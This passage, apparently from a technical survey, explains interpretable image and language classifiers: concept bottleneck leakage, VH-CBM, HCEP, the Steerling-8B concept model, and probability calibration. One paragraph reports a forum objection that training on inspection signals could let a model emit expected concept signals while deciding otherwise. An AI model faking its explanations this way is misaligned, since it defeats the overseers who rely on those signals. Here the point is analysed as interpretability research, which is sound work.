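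Some models predicted well despite poor concepts. On the coloured shapes, where the task was to find a red pill, LF-CBM reached an F1 score of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on human labels. But its concepts were inaccurate, and its leakage was 0.64, compared with 0.18 for the other model. On celebrities, every model had an F1 score of at least 0.95, yet VLG-CBM's leakage was 0.92. Users could not tell from the predictions of such models that the explanations were largely wrong.

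### Why random words can work

Some of these models use up to ten thousand concepts. With so many, the concepts hardly need to mean anything. If CLIP describes a picture by a list z of 768 numbers, each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The scores are therefore Tz, where T is a table with one row per phrase, and the head computes

logits = W(Tz) + b = (WT)z + b

The product WT is a plain linear head on CLIP's features. If T has at least 768 rows that point in sufficiently different directions, some choice of W reproduces any plain head exactly. This holds whether the phrases are "red beak" and "black wings" or random words from a dictionary. With random words, the model would produce the same class probabilities and an exact list of contributions from concepts such as "teapot" and "Tuesday".

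The algebra applies to models that pass CLIP's scores directly to an unrestricted linear head. It doesn't exactly describe LaBo, which restricts its weights with a softmax, or LF-CBM, which trains a separate backbone, but experiments support the same conclusion. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports that leakage grows with the number of random concepts. Debole and colleagues also cite work on VLG-CBM as evidence that large vocabularies can preserve information about the class even when the concepts are meaningless. When they limited LF-CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM to the 112 human concepts for birds, all three predicted the species less well than in their original publications. The human concepts are sufficient to identify the species, so Debole and colleagues hypothesize that the larger vocabularies had helped by letting more information through.

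One response is to limit how many concepts each class may use. In an idealised case where words point in random directions, k randomly chosen words capture on average k/768 of the squared length of a class's weights in a plain head.

| Random words per class | Share captured |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 6.5% |
| 384 | 50% |
| 768 | 100% |

With five words per class, random words should therefore do badly, and a model that still does well must have found concepts that matter. The limit is weaker if the model can search a large vocabulary, because choosing the best five of 10,000 random words for each class would raise the share captured from 0.7% to about 9%. A model can also be accurate while capturing only a small share, since easy classes can be told apart with very little information.

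LF-CBM and VLG-CBM both penalise the number of nonzero weights, and Debole and colleagues report earlier findings that such sparsity can reduce leakage. But sparsity doesn't guarantee good concepts, since VLG-CBM still shows leakage on celebrities. A short list of concepts is easier to check, but someone still has to confirm that each score measures the concept it is named after.

### Adding a few human labels

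*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines machine features with a small number of human labels. Its model, VH-CBM, uses CLIP only to find similar pictures, not to detect properties such as a bird's red beak. It then spreads the human labels from labelled pictures to similar ones.

It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby examples and also estimates its own uncertainty. The influence of a labelled picture depends on its distance from the new one:

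similarity = α² × exp(−distance² / 2ρ²)

The constants α and ρ are learned. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is 1%. A picture far from every labelled example therefore gets an uncertain concept score. The model also uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label next.

In the main tests, people labelled concepts in 340 pictures, or 7% of the training pictures for birds and 4.8% for skin lesions. The table compares the results with those of other concept models. Concept quality is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. DINO is a vision model that Debole and colleagues tried in place of CLIP.

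| Model | Human-labelled pictures | Birds, class F1 | Birds, concept quality | Skin, class F1 | Skin, concept quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | All | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 340 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| LaBo | None | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LF-CBM | None | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
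| VH-CBM with CLIP | 340 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| VH-CBM with DINO | 340 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

LF-CBM predicted bird species almost as well as the fully labelled model, but its concept scores ranked pictures no better than chance, so class accuracy was again a poor measure of concept quality. With 340 labelled pictures, VH-CBM's concepts on skin lesions were much better than those of any model without human labels. On birds, they were only slightly better than VLG-CBM's, because Grounding DINO's labels were already good.

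VH-CBM also predicted bird species much better than the fully labelled model despite having fewer labels, probably because its pretrained features were stronger. Just switching from CLIP to DINO features raised the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.88.

The uncertainty makes a class probability harder to explain, because VH-CBM draws many possible sets of concept scores, applies the softmax to each, and averages the results. A user who sees only the average concept scores can't reproduce that probability. For example, if one of two classes were equally likely to have a logit 4 above the other's or 2 below it, its average probability would be 0.55, but the average lead of 1 would give 0.73. VH-CBM's concept scores are much better calibrated than those of the other models. However, Debole and colleagues did not report how much leakage VH-CBM had in these tests, so the better scores don't establish that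 the head uses only what the concept names describe.

### Concepts arranged in a tree

In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) limit the number of concepts for each picture instead of for each class. They also require the concepts to be consistent with one another, so that an explanation for a cat cannot include "vehicle".

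Their method, called HCEP, arranges the classes in a tree, such as animal, mammal, cat. It represents each class by the average CLIP features of its training pictures and each broader category by the average of the categories below it. The concepts are the differences between neighbouring levels, so they add up to the class:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

For a new picture, HCEP starts at the top of the tree. At each level it finds the branch that best matches the part of the picture's features not yet explained, recalculates the weights of all the concepts chosen so far, and subtracts what they explain. It follows several paths at once, up to 32 on ImageNet, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the result. It then keeps the path that leaves the least unexplained and passes its weights to a linear head. An explanation has about 5 concepts on CIFAR-100, a collection of small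 pictures in 100 classes, and up to 14 on ImageNet.

HCEP's concepts matched the correct path more closely than those of the other interpretable methods on all three datasets, and its classification accuracy was similar. With only a few training pictures per class, such as 12 on ImageNet, HCEP was also more accurate than those methods. A concept bottleneck model has to learn each concept detector from labelled pictures, whereas HCEP only needs to average the pictures' features.

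But the last concept on each path already singles out the class. Finding the correct path is therefore almost the same as classifying the picture, and a reader learns little from "animal, mammal, cat" about what in the picture looks like a cat. To describe the differences between concepts in visual terms, Nguyen and colleagues look up the phrases closest to each difference and have GPT-5 summarise them. For the step from "bear" to "polar bear", the phrases include "white cue ball", and the summary is "thick matte white fur blending with snow". These descriptions are post-hoc explanations of the concepts and are not used in the prediction.

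### Accuracy against the same backbone

The fairest way to measure how much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses is to compare it with a plain linear head on the same backbone. Koh and colleagues made a similar comparison on birds, and the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points, depending on the training method. The main tests of the two 2026 methods, HCEP and VH-CBM, lack such a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues compare HCEP with a black-box classifier that picks the class whose average features are most similar to the input's, which is usually a weaker baseline than a trained head. Debole and colleagues compare VH-CBM only with other concept models.

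VH-CBM's F1 score of 0.88 on birds is in the same range as the 87.8% accuracy of classification by components, although the measures and backbones differ. Concept models can therefore compete with other interpretable image classifiers in 2026. Without a baseline that uses an ordinary head on the same DINO features, nobody can tell how much accuracy they lose. A model that passes CLIP's scores through two linear steps can lose almost no accuracy, but by the random-word argument, this is not evidence that its concepts are good.

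## Steerling-8B, a language model that splits each token's score into concepts

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To fill a gap in a text, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, as an image network does for bird species. One can therefore ask, for every word a chatbot writes, where its probability comes from.

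Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with about eight billion learned parameters, splits each token's logit into contributions from concepts such as "academic and commercial publishing". Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues gave a full account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026). They also work for Guide Labs, so nearly all the evidence in this section comes from the developer.

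Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and predicts a token for each, whereas most language models write one token at a time from left to right. It fills in the prediction with the highest probability, recalculates the rest, and repeats this until the block is full. The probabilities therefore determine both the tokens it chooses and the order in which it writes them. Its vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, about a hundred times the number of classes in ImageNet.

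### From hidden state to logit

For each position, the backbone produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary language model passes this list straight to the classification head. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first rewrites it as a sum:

hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

One small network gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. These concepts have names and labelled examples. Another network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model develops on its own, without names during training. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each concept's embedding by its activation and adds up the results. To keep explanations short, it uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones. The residual is the rest of the hidden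 state.

Because the head is linear, each token's logit splits in the same way. Each concept's contribution to the logit is its activation times a number that measures how well its embedding matches the token's weights in the head. The invented example below shows three candidate tokens for the blank in "The doctor prescribed a ___".

| Part | Activation | "drug" | "book" | "trip" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
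| Known: medicine | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × −1.0 = −0.9 |
| Known: travel | 0.1 | 0.1 × −1.0 = −0.1 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
| Residual | | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Logit | | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability | | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The unknown concept adds 0.5 to the logit for "drug", but it adds more to the logits of both rivals. Without it, the probability of "drug" would be 0.84 instead of 0.81. Madsen and colleagues rank concepts by their contributions to the tokens the model wrote, so this concept would appear as support for "drug" even though it made the word less likely. As with additive models, the contributions to one logit are not enough to explain a probability.

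The three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, but only because the residual is defined as the difference between that state and the other two parts. Replacing all the activations with random numbers would change the residual but leave every token's probability the same. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good, which depends on how large the residual is and whether the activations match the concepts' names.

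An earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept a residual because the model was considerably less capable without it in their tests. The residual works like the side channels in some concept bottleneck models, except that its contribution is visible.

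Like other readable heads, the module explains only the last step of the calculation, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. They also offer two other tools. One estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank, which is a fair comparison because the model saw many blanks in training. The other finds training passages similar to the output. The announcement described these passages as the data that drove the output, but the paper claims only that they are similar to it.

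### Labels for a trillion tokens

A concept bottleneck for birds needs about a hundred concepts. A model that writes about anything needs far more, and Madsen and colleagues found no existing list that was large and varied enough. They made their own in three steps:

1. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model, Mistral-Small, tag each passage with descriptive phrases. This produced 14 million different tags.
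2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral-Small name the others, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts and used it to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. They also gave it about 125 labels for matters such as tone and references to demographic groups.

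Madsen and colleagues had Mistral-Small rate how relevant each label was to its passage, from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. They count a rating of 2 as a success, although their instructions to the judge define 2 as a tangential connection or a surface-level mention. Mistral-Small was also judging labels derived from its own tags, but people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is some reassurance. Still, the labels Steerling-8B learned its concepts from were only moderately relevant on average.

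### How training shapes the concepts

Training combines four penalties. The first is the usual cross-entropy loss for the missing tokens.

The second penalises the model for missing a labelled concept or detecting one without a label. Each label covers a whole passage, so the model combines the activations at individual tokens into one probability:

probability that the concept appears = 1 − (product of 1 − activation over the tokens)

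Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. During training, the product covers only the blanked-out tokens. The model doesn't learn from the labels which words express a concept. An activation of only 0.01 at each of 150 tokens would give a probability of 0.78.

The third penalty trains the unknown concepts to represent the part of the hidden state that the correct known concepts don't capture. The fourth discourages linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information.

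Madsen and colleagues also try to limit leakage. Early in training, they replace the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, so the head learns what the labels mean. They do this less and less often and stop by the end of mid-training, a 150-billion-token stage that follows the main 1.2-trillion-token stage. They have to stop eventually because the model has no labels when in use. But from then on, the cross-entropy loss can encourage leakage, as it does in jointly trained concept bottleneck models.

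They call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes one of these variables.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for such changes.
- *Interpretation*: the human description of each variable is accurate.
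- *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

The arithmetic guarantees agreement for the last step. In the example, lowering "medicine" from 0.9 to 0 with everything else fixed reduces the logit for "drug" by exactly 1.8. Interpretation and coverage, however, have to be tested. The definition sets no minimum for coverage, so a model could qualify even if its concepts accounted for little of each prediction.

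### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding the sizes of the known and unknown contributions to a logit, then dividing by the summed sizes of all three parts. In the example, the known concepts contribute 1.7 to "drug", the unknown concept 0.5 and the residual 0.3, so coverage is 2.2/2.5, or 88%. Steerling-8B's actual average is 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests.

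This figure combines known concepts, which have names, with unknown concepts, which don't. If the known concepts contributed 0.2 to "drug" and the unknown one 2.0, the share would still be 88%, but the known concepts would account for little of the score. A high share therefore doesn't show that a person can interpret most of the prediction. People can inspect an unknown concept after training and name it, but that name is a post-hoc explanation.

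Guide Labs also tested the model without its residual and found only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the known and unknown concepts together were enough for those tasks. This is less surprising because training regularly removed the residual at random to make the model rely on it less. A more informative test would remove the unknown concepts too.

Contributions from individual unknown concepts are also somewhat arbitrary. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build all 101,196 unknown embeddings from the same 256 directions. The embeddings therefore overlap heavily, and many different combinations of unknown concepts would add up to the same total. The known embeddings overlap less, but there are still about eight times as many of them as dimensions in the hidden state. Having more directions than dimensions involves superposition, although Madsen and colleagues write that the module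 avoids it because each concept has its own embedding. Separate embeddings don't remove the overlap.

### Whether the names fit

Guide Labs report that the model detects known concepts in new text with an area under the ROC curve of 96.2%. The paper instead reports a concept loss of 0.002, which is hard to interpret because it is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight concepts, as in one of the paper's tests, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would already score about 0.0022. The 96.2% is better evidence, although it measures agreement with automatic labels, not human judgment.

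Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and rated the words incoherent in 17%.

Annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

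| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The concept library | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The library's names beat the human ones, so Mistral-Small did not just invent fluent labels for meaningless clusters. The annotators may have lacked the expertise to name technical concepts, which would favour the library. More importantly, the study tested the names against words in labelled text and did not test whether they also describe Steerling-8B's activations.

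A separate measure comes closer to answering that question. For each concept, Madsen and colleagues found the tokens whose logits the concept's embedding raises most, and had Mistral-Small rate how well those tokens match the concept's name. The average rating after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means that most of them fit.

A concept can pass this test and still leak information about another concept. In the paper's example, an activation called "sports" also carries information about gender. The correlation penalty would not detect this, because it compares the known concepts as a whole with the unknown ones and doesn't check what each known concept contains.

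### Steering the model with its concepts

If the model uses a concept, strengthening that concept should change the text. Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden states in several layers. They tested this on 72 random concepts and had a language model rate how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low.

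| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, steering made the concepts appear more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active, however strong the steering. The model had embeddings for these concepts, but adding them did not even trigger the corresponding detectors.

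Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions. They therefore added embeddings during mid-training and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and raising the probability of words typical of it. In a comparison of two short training runs, this step raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and hardly changed results on ordinary benchmarks.

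Steering is useful for controlling the model, but its success is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. The model learned during training to respond to an added embedding, so its response doesn't show that the same concept was responsible for a word in unsteered text. Steering also changes the hidden states in several layers, whereas an explanation concerns only the final sum.

A forum post about the announcement, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects more generally that the design is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to produce the expected signals while making its decisions in some other way, so that its concepts would look meaningful without having any causal effect.

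In the final sum, whether a concept's activation affects the logit depends on whether the residual is held fixed. If it is, changing the activation changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. If the residual is recalculated, it cancels the change and the logit stays the same. The objection is stronger for earlier parts of the network. The backbone could arrive at "drug" through other computations and activate "medicine" only because the passage is about medicine, as the labels require. The contribution of 1.8 would then be calculated correctly but would poorly explain why the model produced the word. The post responded to the announcement, before the paper came out, and reports no tests of its own.

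### Whether the cost grows with size

To see how much the concepts hurt performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of small models: an ordinary left-to-right model, an ordinary diffusion model, and a version of each with the concept module. For each family, they trained models of different sizes at several compute budgets. They then fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each budget, in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to some exponent.

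The concept module changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. A difference in the exponent makes the ratio between the two losses change with compute, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as a small, fixed offset and not a penalty that grows with scale. With a difference of 0.010, the ratio changes by about 2% for every tenfold increase in compute. The change favours the concept models, which would eventually overtake the ordinary ones if the trend continued.

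The researchers doubt that it would. Every model in the experiment had the same list of concepts, which hampers a small model much more than a large one because the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. As this share shrinks, concept models seem to improve unusually fast. The experiment gives no sign that the performance loss grows with model size, but it cannot show how much loss remains in big models.

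The paper refers to three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for the small concept models differ only by a factor of about 31. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This suggests that concept models improve fairly predictably with scale, but measuring how much the concept design worsens performance at this size would take an ordinary model trained on the same data.

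Ismail and colleagues made such paired comparisons at smaller sizes. They trained left-to-right and diffusion models at three sizes, each with and without the module, and tested them on five benchmarks. The two accuracy curves in each pair nearly overlapped.

Interpretability improved with compute on all four of the paper's measures. The table compares Steerling-8B's actual values with two predictions, both based on the small diffusion models.

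| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and unknown parts | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share carried by concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between names and tokens | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

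Madsen and colleagues point out that the overlap was lower than compute alone predicted. But it was far higher than the prediction from size and data, which fitted the small models better. Instruction tuning then nearly doubled the overlap, so the known and unknown concepts are least separate in the version people would talk to. The first three measures closely match penalties used in training, so their improvement shows that larger models got better at these training tasks. This is only indirect evidence that people would understand those models better.

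### Benchmark results

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives some of the scores in per cent. MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, GSM8K contains school word problems, and Math contains harder mathematical problems.

| Model | Average of 7 tests | MMLU | GSM8K | Math | Instruction-tuned, average of 6 tests |
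|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 51.7 |

According to the paper, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers' average. The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points, or 11%, behind. That average includes two much weaker models, and the other four are 8 to 16 points ahead of Steerling-8B. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, leads by 10 points. After instruction tuning, the gap to the peers' average grows to 26%.

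Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Its score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during mid-training, which added more mathematical text. On the other six tests it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek.

These comparisons don't isolate how much the concepts reduce Steerling-8B's performance, because the model also had less compute than its peers and different training data. Most of the peers' scores come from their own developers' reports, which may have used different test procedures. OLMo 2 scored 79.8 on one science test, where no other model in the table exceeds 54, which suggests that the procedures differed.

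The peer models date from 2023 to 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of them. Steerling-8B shows that a small language model can include a concept module and remain useful. Madsen and colleagues also suggest that a frontier model with concepts is feasible, but they are extrapolating from their scaling experiments.

### Other language models built to be interpretable

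Sun and colleagues took a narrower approach in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). According to Madsen and colleagues, Sun's team had ChatGPT write concepts for particular tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews or sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A person can check a short list like this much more easily than 33,732 concepts. But the list covers only the subjects it was written for, so it could not account for every word a general chatbot produces.

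PRISM, which Ley and colleagues presented in 2026, builds each prediction from a small mixture of learned prototypes instead of named concepts. The mixture has no negative weights, and each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples. Madsen and colleagues note that PRISM is much smaller than Steerling-8B.

PRISM and Steerling-8B differ most in how they connect an output to training data. PRISM uses the same prototypes to make a prediction and to find the related training examples. Steerling-8B needs a separate network, trained afterwards, to translate its hidden states into another model's representation before it can search for similar passages. Its links to training data are therefore a post-hoc explanation, although its concept contributions are part of the prediction. PRISM doesn't name what its examples have in common, so a reader has to work it out, as with the stored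 image parts of a prototype network.

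## Whether readable probabilities are also correct

An explanation can show how a network arrived at a probability of 0.90 without showing that about nine in ten such predictions are right. This matters when a decision depends on the probability. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes medical systems that send images to a physician when the network's confidence is low. In such a system, no physician reviews the image if the network is wrong but confident.

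A model can be readable or well calibrated without being both. Suppose an additive model adds 1.2 for a crest and 1.0 for a red breast, and a sigmoid turns the total of 2.2 into a probability of 0.90 for "cardinal". If only 60 in 100 birds with both features are cardinals, the model is badly calibrated, even though a reader can see exactly how it reached 0.90.

A black-box network's probabilities can also be made to match observed frequencies without becoming readable. Suppose the network gives 1,000 photographs, not used in training, a probability between 0.8 and 1 for "cardinal", and 720 of them show cardinals. The output for every photograph in that range can then be replaced with 0.72, and the other ranges can be treated the same way, but nobody can tell why a particular photograph fell into its range. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) tests a more readable grouping,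 in which each leaf of a decision tree is a group of inputs that a person can describe.

A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. A model that answers "cat" with a probability of 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores the pictures.

### Expected calibration error

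The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct:

ECE = Σ (predictions in the bin / all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions in three bins.

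| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100 | | | | 0.08 |

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.77 and the share correct is 0.73, so the ECE drops to 0.04 because the low bin's underconfidence cancels part of the high bin's overconfidence. More bins cause the opposite problem, because each then holds too few predictions. In Pavlovic's example, nine predictions have an ECE of 0.10 with five bins, but 0.18 or 0.24 with ten, depending on whether a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes in the bin below or above that boundary.

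Chance also inflates the ECE. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) points out that even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. If ten predictions each have a true 70% chance of being right, exactly seven will be right only 27% of the time. For these reasons, *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports the Brier score next to the ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins and, unlike the ECE, penalises a calibrated model whose confidence doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

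ECE ignores every probability except the highest. Pavlovic describes two networks that give the same top probability to "no creature" but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal". Their ECE would be the same, although a self-driving car might need to react differently. Class-wise calibration checks each class separately, so of all the pictures that get 0.1 for "person", one in ten should show a person. Someone who wants to rely on the finch's 0.09 as well as the cardinal's 0.67 needs this stricter kind of calibration.

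### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Penso explains that this is partly because they can overfit the cross-entropy loss without overfitting the classification. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by enlarging its logits. Doubling the toy network's logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the cardinal's probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss for a cardinal from 0.41 to 0.14. A readable head does not prevent this if training uses the same loss.

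The most common remedy is temperature scaling. After training, one divides all logits by a single number T before applying the softmax, choosing the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, the toy network's probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

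Dividing the logits by 2 barely changes an additive explanation, because every contribution shrinks by the same factor and their proportions stay the same. The cardinal's logit of 2 was the sum of 3 and −1. After division it is 1, the sum of 1.5 and −0.5. In an additive model, each curve becomes flatter by the same factor.

Temperature scaling does more damage to designs whose contributions add up to the probability itself. In the small ProtoTree described earlier, the tanager's probability was 0.70, of which one leaf contributed 0.68. Applying a temperature requires taking the logarithms of the probabilities first. With T = 2, the tanager's probability falls to 0.52, which is less than that leaf's contribution. Mixing the output with equal probabilities for all classes would also lower the confidence but keep the sum exact, because it multiplies every contribution by the same factor and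 adds a constant to the total.

A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between classes. *Mochi* (2026) shows this with artificial data for a classifier that scores a class by the dot product of an input's features z and the class's prototype p. The experiment shifts all features and prototypes by the same vector t, which changes the score to

(z + t)·(p + t) = z·p + t·p + z·t + t·t

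The last two terms are the same for every class and cancel in the softmax, but t·p differs from class to class. The ECE was 0.44, and temperature scaling only reduced it to about 0.22. A classifier that used the distance between z and p would not have this problem, since shifting both by t leaves the distance unchanged.

### Interpretable and ordinary networks on the same data

Few papers compare the calibration of an interpretable network with that of an ordinary one. *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) does so for a prototype network that detects flaws in aerospace materials. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.027, compared with 0.024 for an ordinary network with the same ResNet-50 backbone, and both had a Brier score of 0.029. The difference in ECE is too small to matter. The ordinary network needed a temperature of 1.6, so it had been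 overconfident before the correction.

*Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026) tests a classifier for brain recordings that bases its diagnosis only on a selected part of the evidence, so that people can audit it. The table compares its ECE with those of two heads without this restriction.

| Recordings | Auditable bottleneck | Linear head | Axis-Concat head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUAB (abnormal activity) | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
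| TUEV (six kinds of event) | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| TUSZ (seizures) | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

The bottleneck was the best calibrated on two datasets and the worst on the third. The dataset mattered more than the design, since all three heads did badly on TUEV.

These two comparisons give no evidence that readable networks are worse calibrated, but they cover narrow tasks and may not generalise to 200 bird species or 1,000 ImageNet classes. There seem to be no published calibration measurements for B-cos networks. Böhle and colleagues train them with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which in principle favours probabilities that match frequencies. The target for wrong classes is 1/C, where C is the number of classes, but this barely affects the match when C is large. If 70% of indistinguishable pictures show a class, the average target is 0.70 + 0.30/C, or 0.7003 on ImageNet.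 The trained networks may not come close to this value, since ordinary networks often end up overconfident. Classification by components is at a disadvantage because its margin loss doesn't tie the outputs to frequencies.

### Concept scores that are not probabilities

In a concept bottleneck model, the concept scores need calibration too. A reader who sees "crest: 0.9" will probably assume that nine in ten birds with that score have a crest. Debole and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper on VH-CBM, the model that spreads a few human labels to similar pictures. They measured calibration without bins by sorting the predictions by score, keeping a running total of outcome minus score, and dividing the range of that total by the number of predictions. A result of zero means perfect calibration. The first row of the table shows the share of concept labels that are positive.

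| | Coloured shapes | Celebrities | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| LaBo | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| LF-CBM | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck, all labels | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Linear probe on CLIP, 340 labelled pictures | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
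| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled pictures | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

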